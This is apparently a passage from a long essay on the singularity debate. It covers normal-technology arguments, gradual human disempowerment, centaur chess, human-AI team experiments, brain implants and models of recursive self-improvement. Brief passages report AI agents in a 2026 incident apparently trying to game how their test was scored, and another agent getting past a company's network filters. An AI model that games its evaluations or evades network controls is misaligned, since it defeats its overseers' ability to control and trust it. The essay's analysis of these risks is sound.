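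Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects even though they call it "normal", and they admit that few people foresaw some that have already appeared, such as the delusions that some users develop during long conversations with flattering chatbots. In Prospect in 2025, Ethan Zuckerman sympathised with the thesis but worried about the word "normal". He thought radiology fitted the thesis well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

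The sharpest disagreement comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself recursively within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will be so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI are outside the machine. For example, an AI that had redesigned itself would still have to wait for the results of a five-year clinical trial. In a footnote they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. The concession is fair, but it fits poorly with their statement that recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them.

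Narayanan and Kapoor also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because they expect society to change slowly even if the technology advances quickly. Most test results from 2026 therefore don't affect their view, and the evidence has to come from how people use AI. Narayanan told Persuasion, an online magazine, that people had adopted AI fastest in software engineering and that its capabilities were most advanced there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. This is roughly what one would expect if writing code was never the main bottleneck.

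Their more specific claims have held up less well. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because a good team with simple tools can already get nearly all the achievable accuracy. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. On persuasion, at least, the critics' case has become stronger. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems had out-persuaded debating champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the prediction has not quite failed, but it now looks much less likely to hold.

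Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that people could control AI systems without first giving them the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Two months after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, another of OpenAI's agents got past the company's network filters. These failures are evidence that control is harder than the essay assumed, though they do not show that it is impossible.

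### Coevolution and what computers lack

Edward Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, agrees that machines will not simply replace humans, but he thinks people have less control over technology than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. In his book *The Coevolution* (2020), he argues that technology develops more through a Darwinian process than through top-down design. People alter their software, the software alters their habits and culture, and people with different habits then make different software. Lee gives arguments for and against counting digital machines as living things. He thinks a continuing symbiosis is more likely than the destruction of humanity, because people and machines depend on each other.

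This coevolution resembles Licklider's partnership, except that nobody planned it. It does not guarantee that both sides benefit, since parasites and their hosts also coevolve. Mutual dependence is a better reason for optimism, but it might not last. Computers depend on people to build power stations and run chip factories, and that dependence will shrink as machines take over the work.

Robert Logan, a physicist, and Adriana Braga, who studies communication, reject the idea that computers could become smarter than people. In "The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes" (2017), they argue that believers in the singularity reduce intelligence to logic and calculation and ignore everything else that human thought depends on. They say computers lack qualities such as curiosity, imagination, intuition, emotion, purpose, values, judgement and humour. If thinking well requires wanting things and caring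 how they turn out, more skills alone would not make a computer as smart as a person.

One reply is to judge intelligence by behaviour, as Chalmers did. Results in mathematics support this reply. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Mathematicians usually say that such work takes imagination and intuition. Either the model has something equivalent, or the problems can be solved without them. In both cases, computers' supposed lack of imagination and intuition is no longer a reliable guide to what they cannot do.

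Purpose is harder to judge, because people chose those problems. The Hugging Face attack is more relevant. METR, a research organisation that investigated it, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their test was scored, so they were at least behaving as if they had aims that nobody had given them. Test scores are not evidence about whether a machine feels joy, pleasure or anything else, so the results of 2026 don't affect that part of Logan and Braga's case.

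### How people could lose influence gradually

If the mutual dependence Lee describes weakened, people might lose influence without any machine setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen. The paper starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want, partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

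In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. Companies serve consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because companies need workers. If AI did most of the work, wages would stop supplying that money. Companies would have less reason to produce what people wanted and more reason to produce what other AI-run companies would buy.

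States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its income from something like oil and has less need to keep its citizens content. Dependence on people also limits what a government can do, since police and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated police force would weaken this limit because it would not refuse orders and might stop protests before they began.

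The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas spread through people, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Machines that wrote, selected and passed on ideas would remove this safeguard, because an ideology could then spread without living followers. As a minor early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Several of those models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

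All of this could happen without AI systems plotting against anyone or even disobeying. Each company that replaces its staff and each government department that automates its work may get exactly what it asked for. Those that hold back lose out to those that automate, much like the companies in Hendrycks's story that compete to supervise their AI less.

People might try to use one system to correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could make matters worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, it would solve the economic problem for as long as it acted in the people's interest. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, which would give it power over them when they had already lost much of their influence over it because it no longer relied on their taxes.

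Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, one mild and one severe. In the first, relative disempowerment, people become richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In the second, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines can use these resources more profitably. They think this could end in human extinction.

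Machines could come to outweigh human abilities in significance, much as the common summary of the singularity describes, without superhuman intelligence. A machine that did an ordinary office job as well as an average employee, at half the cost, would weaken that employee's position. The most extreme scenarios, such as a culture that changes too fast for humans to follow, probably require machines that surpass us, but people could lose a great deal of influence before then, which would change their relationship with machines without Vinge's singularity.

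### Would people let it happen?

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks the account leaves out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback in gradual scenarios only makes matters worse, as if societies would head towards disaster without noticing or fighting back. He expects people to form movements for and against AI, and to resent systems that seem to restrict their freedom. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while the Chinese government can control how companies deploy it. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to occur despite all of these differences.

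Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They think competition between states would wear down the more cautious ones, and that the companies gaining most from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. But they don't show that such pressures always prevail. Workers, for example, won the right to strike and shorter hours from wealthy employers who also had political influence.

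Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need the people taking part. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first, as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, people would have the least reason to resist when they had the most power to do so. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them, but by then the unrest might achieve much less than he hopes.

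Another objection is that states also serve people they do not need. Most retired people neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Neither case is a complete answer, because pensioners and Norwegians still live among working people whom their governments need. But both suggest that votes and laws have some influence apart from economic need, and that Kulveit and colleagues may give that need too much weight.

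It is also unclear whether humanity as a whole would lose control. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners keep their influence and everyone else loses theirs. That would be terrible for most people, but a few humans dominating the rest is an old kind of problem. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners might not remain in charge either, because AI labour would be too fast, extensive and complex for them to oversee. That is plausible for a large economy, but their argument then depends on a failure of control as well as a fall in demand for human labour.

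### Claims that the singularity has already begun

Some technology leaders think the world has already crossed the threshold. Altman's blog post "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman then writes that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. Since by his account it did not yet exist, the singularity in Vinge's sense had not begun.

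Altman's use of "event horizon" also differs from Vinge's metaphor, and he seems to have meant a point of no return. Vinge's horizon was the limit of what anyone could foresee, but Altman went on to predict that AI systems would probably produce new insights in 2026 and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He also described progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which fits what Yudkowsky called the accelerating change school. His remark that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" more powerful than any human who has ever lived is about machine significance, since he pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it.

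AI systems were considerably more capable by July 2026, when Altman said that the world was now in the singularity. But a system can be better than nearly everyone at mathematics or programming without meeting Vinge's definition. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and said that people still set its research priorities. A system that works to other people's priorities may be very useful, but it is not driving events. Altman's statement is easier to defend as a claim about accelerating change, or about a soft takeoff that is still under way.

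Elon Musk, who owns the company that makes the Grok models, wrote on X on 4 January 2026, "We have entered the Singularity." He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said he did more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Holz's experience is an example of intelligence amplification, but it does not show that he and the machine together were superhuman, since many programmers working without AI have finished several projects over a holiday. At the end of the month Musk called Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, the very early stages of the singularity. He did not define the term either time, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his claims.

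Jedlička's concept of a social singularity might suit these claims better. It occurs when people act as though the technological singularity were under way or inevitable, and their reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before any machine was superhuman, and the reactions might even prevent one from being built. Statements like Altman's and Musk's could help bring about a social singularity whether or not they are true. The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei's call for a slower pace was partly a response to what he expected, but OpenAI paused its training because of what its agents had already done.

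### Views of history and the religious comparison

Fisher and Severini studied the debate over whether AI will transform society and concluded that it depends more on people's beliefs about history than on technical facts. One of their best examples is the long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil saw continuing exponential growth in the historical record, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve that would soon level off. Kurzweil replied that they differed only about how long the levelling off would take.

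Modis's approach is no more neutral than Kurzweil's. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and estimated that it would level off at around 72 per cent. Internet use has since reached about 92 per cent in the United States and is still rising. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so forecasters often cannot tell from the data alone which one to use, and they rely on their assumptions about how progress usually goes.

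Asking experts does not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's trend lines and relied on surveys of researchers instead. But according to Fisher and Severini, about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, so many may already have shared the outlook that the surveys were supposed to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this diagnosis. They describe their position and that of the *AI 2027* group as rival worldviews, with different vocabularies and ways of reading the evidence, and they expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong. This is right about forecasts for 2045, which nobody can check yet, but less true of shorter-term ones. Whether a machine can raise more money than a professional canvasser does not depend on anyone's philosophy of history, and Narayanan and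 Kapoor deserve credit for making a prediction that an experiment could count against.

Critics have often called the singularity a religious story. It resembles one in that a greater intelligence arrives, the present age ends, and some people escape ageing and death. Kurzweil has encouraged the comparison. He called the singularity humanity's destiny, and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue instead, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that writers who speculate about human-level AI treat it less as a technology than as alchemy, a universal solvent for the faults of human institutions.

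In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) replied to journalists and friends who had asked whether the singularity was just a "Rapture of the Nerds". He described Digital Gaia, his scenario in which everyday objects form a superhuman network. If that resembled any religion, he said, it was animism, the belief that spirits inhabit things, not a story about the end of the world. He thought people could find religious analogies everywhere because technology had begun to bear on the deepest questions about the mind.

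Vinge's reply shows how easy such comparisons are to make, and a prediction can resemble a religious story and still be correct. But the charge is stronger against Kurzweil, who treated the singularity as the purpose of the universe's development, than against Vinge, who described several futures without a singularity and gave the years by which he expected his prediction to come true.

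## Does a human working with a machine stay ahead of the machine alone?

On the merger view, a person with a machine should keep beating the machine alone, while on the succession view that lead should be temporary, like Licklider's interim stage. Chess has the longest record on this question, and Vinge proposed it as a testing ground in 1993. Programs already played better than almost all humans, and he asked how much anyone had studied ways for a human to use that power "to get something even better".

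### Chess teams

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, tried the idea five years later, in June 1998. He had lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue the year before. He played six games against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he named Advanced Chess. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, each player had a chess program that could analyse candidate moves at the click of a mouse, and a large database of past games.

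The Independent reported that Kasparov's computer-assisted match against Topalov ended 3–3 and that Kasparov won a play-off without computers. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at unassisted rapid chess a month earlier, so the computers seem to have removed much of his advantage. In 1999 Viswanathan Anand, who was unusually quick with the software, beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1. No engine played alone in either match, so the results are little evidence of whether a team was better than its machine.

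Freestyle chess tournaments allowed a comparison between human-machine teams and machines alone, because anyone could enter as a human, an engine or a team of both, which players called a centaur. Eight main tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. According to ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, two modestly rated amateurs from New England won the first, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Hydra, a specially built chess machine, did not reach the quarter-finals.

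In 2007 an engine running on 32 processors won the qualifying round of the sixth tournament by itself, but it came sixth in the final, as Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Vasik Rajlich, the author of the engine Rybka, won the final playing with his wife Iweta, an international master.

The amateurs' victory suggests that the humans' main contribution was not skill at chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, cites work by Krakowski and colleagues that compared ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Once engines were strong enough, ability at traditional chess predicted results less well, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the engines mattered more.

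Tournament places depend partly on luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a 2013 engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by engines from the same years. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 highest rates of choosing the move Stockfish rated best. But they did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked the performances by average error size. Whether the teams were better than engines in their best years therefore depends on the measure used.

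The most useful count comes from a 30-player chess tournament in 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games between centaurs (humans playing with engines) and unaided engines, the centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 53.5 to 42.5. They had White, which moves first, in 54 of those games, and scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. With equal colours they would have scored about 54 per cent. If centaurs and engines were equally strong, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance roughly one time in eight.

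The conditions were not equal either. Centaurs could use several computers at once and choose among engines that disagreed, but they lost time entering moves by hand and sometimes made clerical mistakes. A private engine on very powerful hardware won four games against them, lost four and drew 22. Some of the centaurs' advantage over the other engines may therefore have come from better equipment.

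In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, described how he used to win by finding plans whose benefits lay too many moves ahead for engines to detect. By the time he won the 32nd world championship, neural-network engines had made this very hard. He finished with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), Nickel put the share of draws in many tournaments at around 98 per cent.

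So many draws also make it hard to tell whether the human partner is contributing. If an engine almost never loses, a partner who adds nothing and one who adds a little will both draw nearly every game. The centaurs' lead may have disappeared, or it may be too small to show in the results.

Other writers have been less cautious. *The Age of the Centaur is Over*, a December 2017 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a human-machine chess team. Its evidence was that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, had convincingly beaten a leading engine, but no centaur played in that match. A later post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), gave stronger evidence, reporting that a program now decides which engine to trust when two disagree, which used to be the human's job.

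### Why the advantage is hard to keep

A weaker partner can still be useful if someone knows when to follow its recommendations. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested this with simulated chess teams. The "human" was Maia, a program trained to imitate the moves of strong amateurs, and its partner was Leela, an engine trained only by playing itself. Whenever the two recommended different moves, a manager chose between them. Every team played 1,000 games against versions of the engine Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

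When the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 40 per cent alone and Leela 35. With a strong engine as manager, the team scored up to 50 per cent. It reached 54 with a manager trained only on which partner's choices led to wins, without being taught the rules of chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein also tried an "oracle" that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would play on. With it the team scored 80 per cent, which shows that the partners' moves could be combined far better than any realistic manager could combine them.

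They then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. The benefit of teamwork shrank, and in the more unequal teams neither realistic manager did better than Leela alone. The oracle still did, by using the weaker player in a few important positions. This supports both views to some extent. A much weaker partner may still have something useful to contribute, but the few occasions when it does become harder to identify as the gap widens. Maia is also a limited stand-in for a person, because it only suggests moves and cannot ask the engine to look deeper at a suspicious line.

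Outside chess, the same problem appears whenever a person reviews a machine's answers and may change them. Let $a$ be the share of cases the machine gets right, $c$ the share of its errors that the human corrects, and $w$ the share of its right answers that the human spoils. The team's accuracy is then

$$a(1 - w) + (1 - a)c$$

and it is higher than the machine's only if

$$w < \frac{(1 - a)c}{a}.$$

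Suppose the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and the human corrects 40 per cent of its errors. In 1,000 cases the machine makes 50 errors, and the human fixes 20. The team is more accurate than the machine alone only if the human changes fewer than 20 of the 950 right answers (about 2.1 per cent) to wrong ones. A human who fixed the same 20 errors but changed 5 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones would lower accuracy to about 92 per cent.

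If the machine improves to 99 per cent, the same reviewer fixes four errors in 1,000 cases, and the team stays ahead only if the reviewer spoils less than about 0.4 per cent of the right answers. Even someone who caught every error would have to leave 99 per cent of the right answers alone. The team can therefore lose its lead just because the machine improves while the human's rate of false alarms stays the same.

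One way around this is to have people review only the doubtful cases. A machine that is 95 per cent accurate makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If it flagged 100 cases that contained 40 of those errors, a reviewer who fixed 40 per cent of the flagged errors would correct 16. The team would then outperform the machine alone as long as the reviewer spoiled fewer than 16 of the 60 right answers in the batch, or about 27 per cent. But this depends on the machine identifying where it is likely to be wrong, and a machine that did this perfectly might not need the reviewer.

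The other is to count some errors as worse than others. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer can raise up to ten false alarms for each missed tumour they catch without doing more harm than good. A hospital might then be right to prefer a team that was less accurate overall.

### What experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed experiments that predate today's systems. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments with 370 separate results. They combined the results using Hedges' $g$, which expresses the difference between two groups as a fraction of the typical spread in scores.

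The teams did much better than humans alone (average $g$ = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (average $g$ = −0.23). The second comparison is demanding because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the scores, while an employer would have to choose in advance. It is still the right comparison for deciding whether the human adds anything to a superior machine.

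The average also combines two opposite results. The team did better than either the human or the AI alone when the human was the better of the two ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, found both patterns. At classifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent.

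The override formula shows how differently people used the AI in these two cases. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. In the review task, if people corrected 40 per cent of the AI's errors, they must also have changed about 20 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

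The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 when choosing between fixed options, but better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically reliable, but the gain in creative tasks was not, since it came from only 34 results. Teams may do better at creative work because it has more distinct parts to share out. For example, a person might supply the idea for a picture while the machine fills in the detail.

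Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, so the same three researchers did a similar review for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. The review covered 420 papers with 1,955 results. Teams again beat humans alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better partner working alone, by 0.35. Hardly any of the studies had appeared in the earlier review, so this is close to an independent confirmation.

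The margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude that the teams' disadvantage has grown since 2024. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included an AI working alone, so most researchers still don't measure what the succession view predicts. Vaccaro and her colleagues checked 30 papers by hand at each stage and excluded work that had not passed peer review, which tends to leave out the newest models. They found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but those studies may also have differed in other ways.

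Medicine has some of the clearest individual trials. In "Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning" (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, and let half of them use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so it also did better than the doctors who used it.

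Goh's group got a different result in 2025, when they asked 92 doctors questions about managing patients, which often have no single right answer. Using GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about 6.5 percentage points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. The doctors used GPT-4 well, but there was still no sign that they improved on its performance.

Members of the public using language models did much worse than the models alone in a 2025 trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford. The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical problems and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details,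 and sometimes missed the right condition when the model mentioned it.

In Bean's trial, most of the loss happened in the conversation, so a better interface might recover much of it. That would bring the team closer to the machine's level, but to exceed it, the person would have to know something the machine did not. Patients often do, since they can feel where it hurts. The trial removed that advantage by giving the models a complete written description. In a real consultation, the machine depends on the patient for most of its information, so "machine alone" may not be a meaningful option.

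All three trials used models that are now well out of date. Newer models probably make fewer errors on cases like these, which would leave less for a doctor to correct. They may also be better at asking for missing details, so their effect on teams could be positive or negative.

### Would a closer connection help?

Many of these are failures of communication, which is why Vinge put so much hope in intimate interfaces between people and computers. In 1993 he thought direct links into the brain were feasible at low rates, and that even 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke victims. He thought engineers might reach about a million bits a second by connecting to the optic nerve, but this would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new high-speed path, instead of using the one from the eyes, would be much harder,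 and he suggested that it might have to be in place while the brain was growing.

Implants have since become useful to people with paralysis, but at rates well below his lower figure. In 2023 a group in San Francisco decoded attempted speech from a paralysed woman's brain at 78 words a minute. Written English carries roughly one bit per letter, so this is about 6.5 bits a second. In 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second. In 2025 another company, Paradromics, announced more than 200 bits a second in tests on sheep. The implant recorded the animals' brain activity while they listened to sounds, and a computer identified the sounds from the recordings.

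The sheep result measured how much information a computer could extract from a brain, which is different from how much its owner can express. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, builds an argument on this difference. An implant with more electrodes can detect a word that someone is reading silently, a movement they are about to cancel or an emotion they would rather not mention. The person has not yet chosen to communicate any of these. They still have to select and confirm the message, and Jiang expects this step to limit the useful rate more and more as the hardware improves.

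The human step may be very slow. In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast people make choices that affect the outcome of a task. For typing, they counted which key a person pressed but not how hard. They found rates of around 10 bits a second for typing, speaking, solving Rubik's cubes and many other activities.

If that limit lies in the brain, a healthy person has little to gain from an implant as an output device, because a fast typist already reaches about 10 bits a second. Vinge's 100 bits a second would be ten times faster than people can decide what to say. The implants of 2023 and 2024 had already reached at least half this limit. They can still greatly help people who cannot move or speak by restoring a normal rate of communication.

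Zheng and Meister's estimate concerns what people do, while Vinge's million bits a second would flow into the brain. The eyes already take in far more than that, and people use very little of it at any moment. People would probably use little of a faster input too, though one that delivered information in a better form might help. Jiang also doubts that anyone could receive a physical skill through an implant. Playing the piano depends on the size and strength of the player's hands, so a pattern of activity copied from one pianist's brain would not fit another's body.

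It isn't certain that the limit lies in the brain. Everyone tested in Zheng and Meister's sources was acting through an ordinary body, and Jiang accepts that people might think faster than their bodies can express. If an implant let a healthy person make considered choices at 50 bits a second, that would be strong evidence that they do.

Without such a stream, a person with an implant would become superhuman only because the machine did nearly all the thinking. A person reads about four words a second. If the machine wrote 100 words a second, the person could read only 4 per cent of its output, however good the connection between them. That makes it difficult to check the machine's work, but it limits giving instructions less. At 10 bits a second, a person could dictate nearly 58,000 words in an eight-hour day, far more than most chief executives need to run a company.

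### Better answers and the right to set goals

All the evidence so far concerns who gives the better answer. The rules set the goal in chess, and the researchers set it in the experiments by choosing how to score the results. In those settings, a human who no longer improves the answers has nothing left to contribute. Elsewhere, someone also has to decide what counts as a good result.

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on a prediction by the writer Gwern Branwen that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years before the human became a liability. One commenter objected that chess has fixed options and hides nothing from the players, so it is a poor guide to everything else people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had themselves used centaur chess to draw general conclusions when it favoured humans. That is a fair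 complaint against them, but it doesn't make chess any more representative.

Even in chess, ten years may be too short an estimate of how long centaurs, teams of a human and an engine, stayed ahead of engines alone. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and centaurs still had a small lead in 2014, 17 years later. If the count starts in about 2006, when ordinary commercial programs became stronger than the world champion, the lead had lasted only eight years by 2014.

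A person can keep the right to set a goal after losing any ability to help reach it. A cancer patient may know much less than her doctors about which treatment would extend her life the longest, but she can still choose a shorter life with fewer side effects. It would be odd to say that an AI had corrected her by predicting her survival more accurately, because her choice expresses a preference rather than an estimate.

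But people's goals can depend on a machine's answers, because the patient may rely on an AI to describe her options. People also delegate smaller goals to reach larger ones. Someone who asks an AI to improve a school must let it decide what "improve" means in hundreds of cases, or else spend as much time deciding as they hoped to save. The right to set goals is most useful to people who can tell whether the machine has met them.

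If people kept that right but added nothing to the answers, machines would not have fully taken over from them, but the two would hardly have merged, since all of the pair's superhuman ability would come from the machine.

### What would settle it

A single contest between a team and a machine can't show which view is right, because both allow the team to be ahead at first. A series of experiments that repeated the same tasks with each new generation of machine would be more useful. Each experiment would need skilled people who had practised with the system, and the machine working alone would need as much computing power and time as the team had. The 2014 chess tournament did not control for that. The experimenters should also record how many errors the humans fixed and how many right answers they replaced with wrong ones, since a team can fail because the humans know nothing useful or because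 they intervene at the wrong times.

The merger view would be better supported if human-machine teams kept their lead over machines alone through several generations of machines, especially in open-ended work such as research or design. If that lead disappeared in one field after another, even when people reviewed only the doubtful cases, the succession view would be right, at least about producing answers. Results so far lean toward the succession view for decisions in which the machine already outperforms the human, but there are too few results on creative work to tell.

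Experiments of this kind would not show whether people will keep the right to set goals. That would require observing whether a person can still refuse when they and a more capable machine disagree about what to do.

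## Does machine-led research speed itself up?

Unlike chess or medical diagnosis, AI research produces better machines, which can then help with the next round of research. Vinge's runaway depends on this feedback. He expected each generation of minds to take less time than the last to create its successor, but he never worked out how strong the feedback would have to be.

### When growth feeds on itself

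Let $A$ be the capability of machines, and suppose that the machines do the research that improves them:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^k$$

Here $c$ sets the initial pace, and $k$ describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate relative to the current level, $cA^{k-1}$. If $k$ is below 1, this rate falls as the machines improve. If $k$ is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If $k$ is above 1, the rate keeps rising and $A$ reaches infinity at a finite time. Starting from $A = 1$, that time is

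$$t^* = \frac{1}{c(k-1)}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ a year and $k = 1.5$, it is 20 years.

| Years | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After ten years, the fastest of these processes has progressed less than twice as far as the slowest, so early data may not be enough to tell which one is under way.

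No real quantity becomes infinite. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a 1960 model in which world population grew like the last column and became infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. But a limit may come very late. If capability in the example were capped at a thousand times its starting level, it would still follow the curve until about eight months before the end of the 20 years.

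Superhuman intelligence, as Vinge describes it, could appear without infinite or even runaway growth. A hundredfold increase takes 18 years if $k$ is 1.5, 46 years if it is 1, and 180 years if it is 0.5. Unless growth hits a limit, machines eventually reach any given level, but $k$ greatly affects how long that takes and so how much time people have to adjust.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but researchers build one system after another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this makes infinite capability much harder to reach. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, capability stays finite at every date, however large the jumps between generations. Capability may stay finite even if the intervals keep shrinking. For example, if successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without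 limit. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

Training time is a problem for Vinge's hard takeoff, which would last less than about 100 hours. A machine that needed a month to train each successor could not produce several generations in that time. It would have to improve faster, for example by rewriting the software that surrounds the model, or make the whole leap in one step.

### How much the human part slows research

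The model leaves people out. While they still do part of the research, their speed limits the speed of the whole. Suppose machines take over a share $s$ of the work and do it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

This gives a speed-up of about 1.35 for a share of 26 per cent and 5 for 80 per cent. Cleverer machines make no further difference unless they also take over or speed up some of the remaining work. By this calculation, the last steps of automation matter most, and research would change more when people left it than at any earlier stage. Going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the speed-up from 5 to 10, and going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it from 50 to 100.

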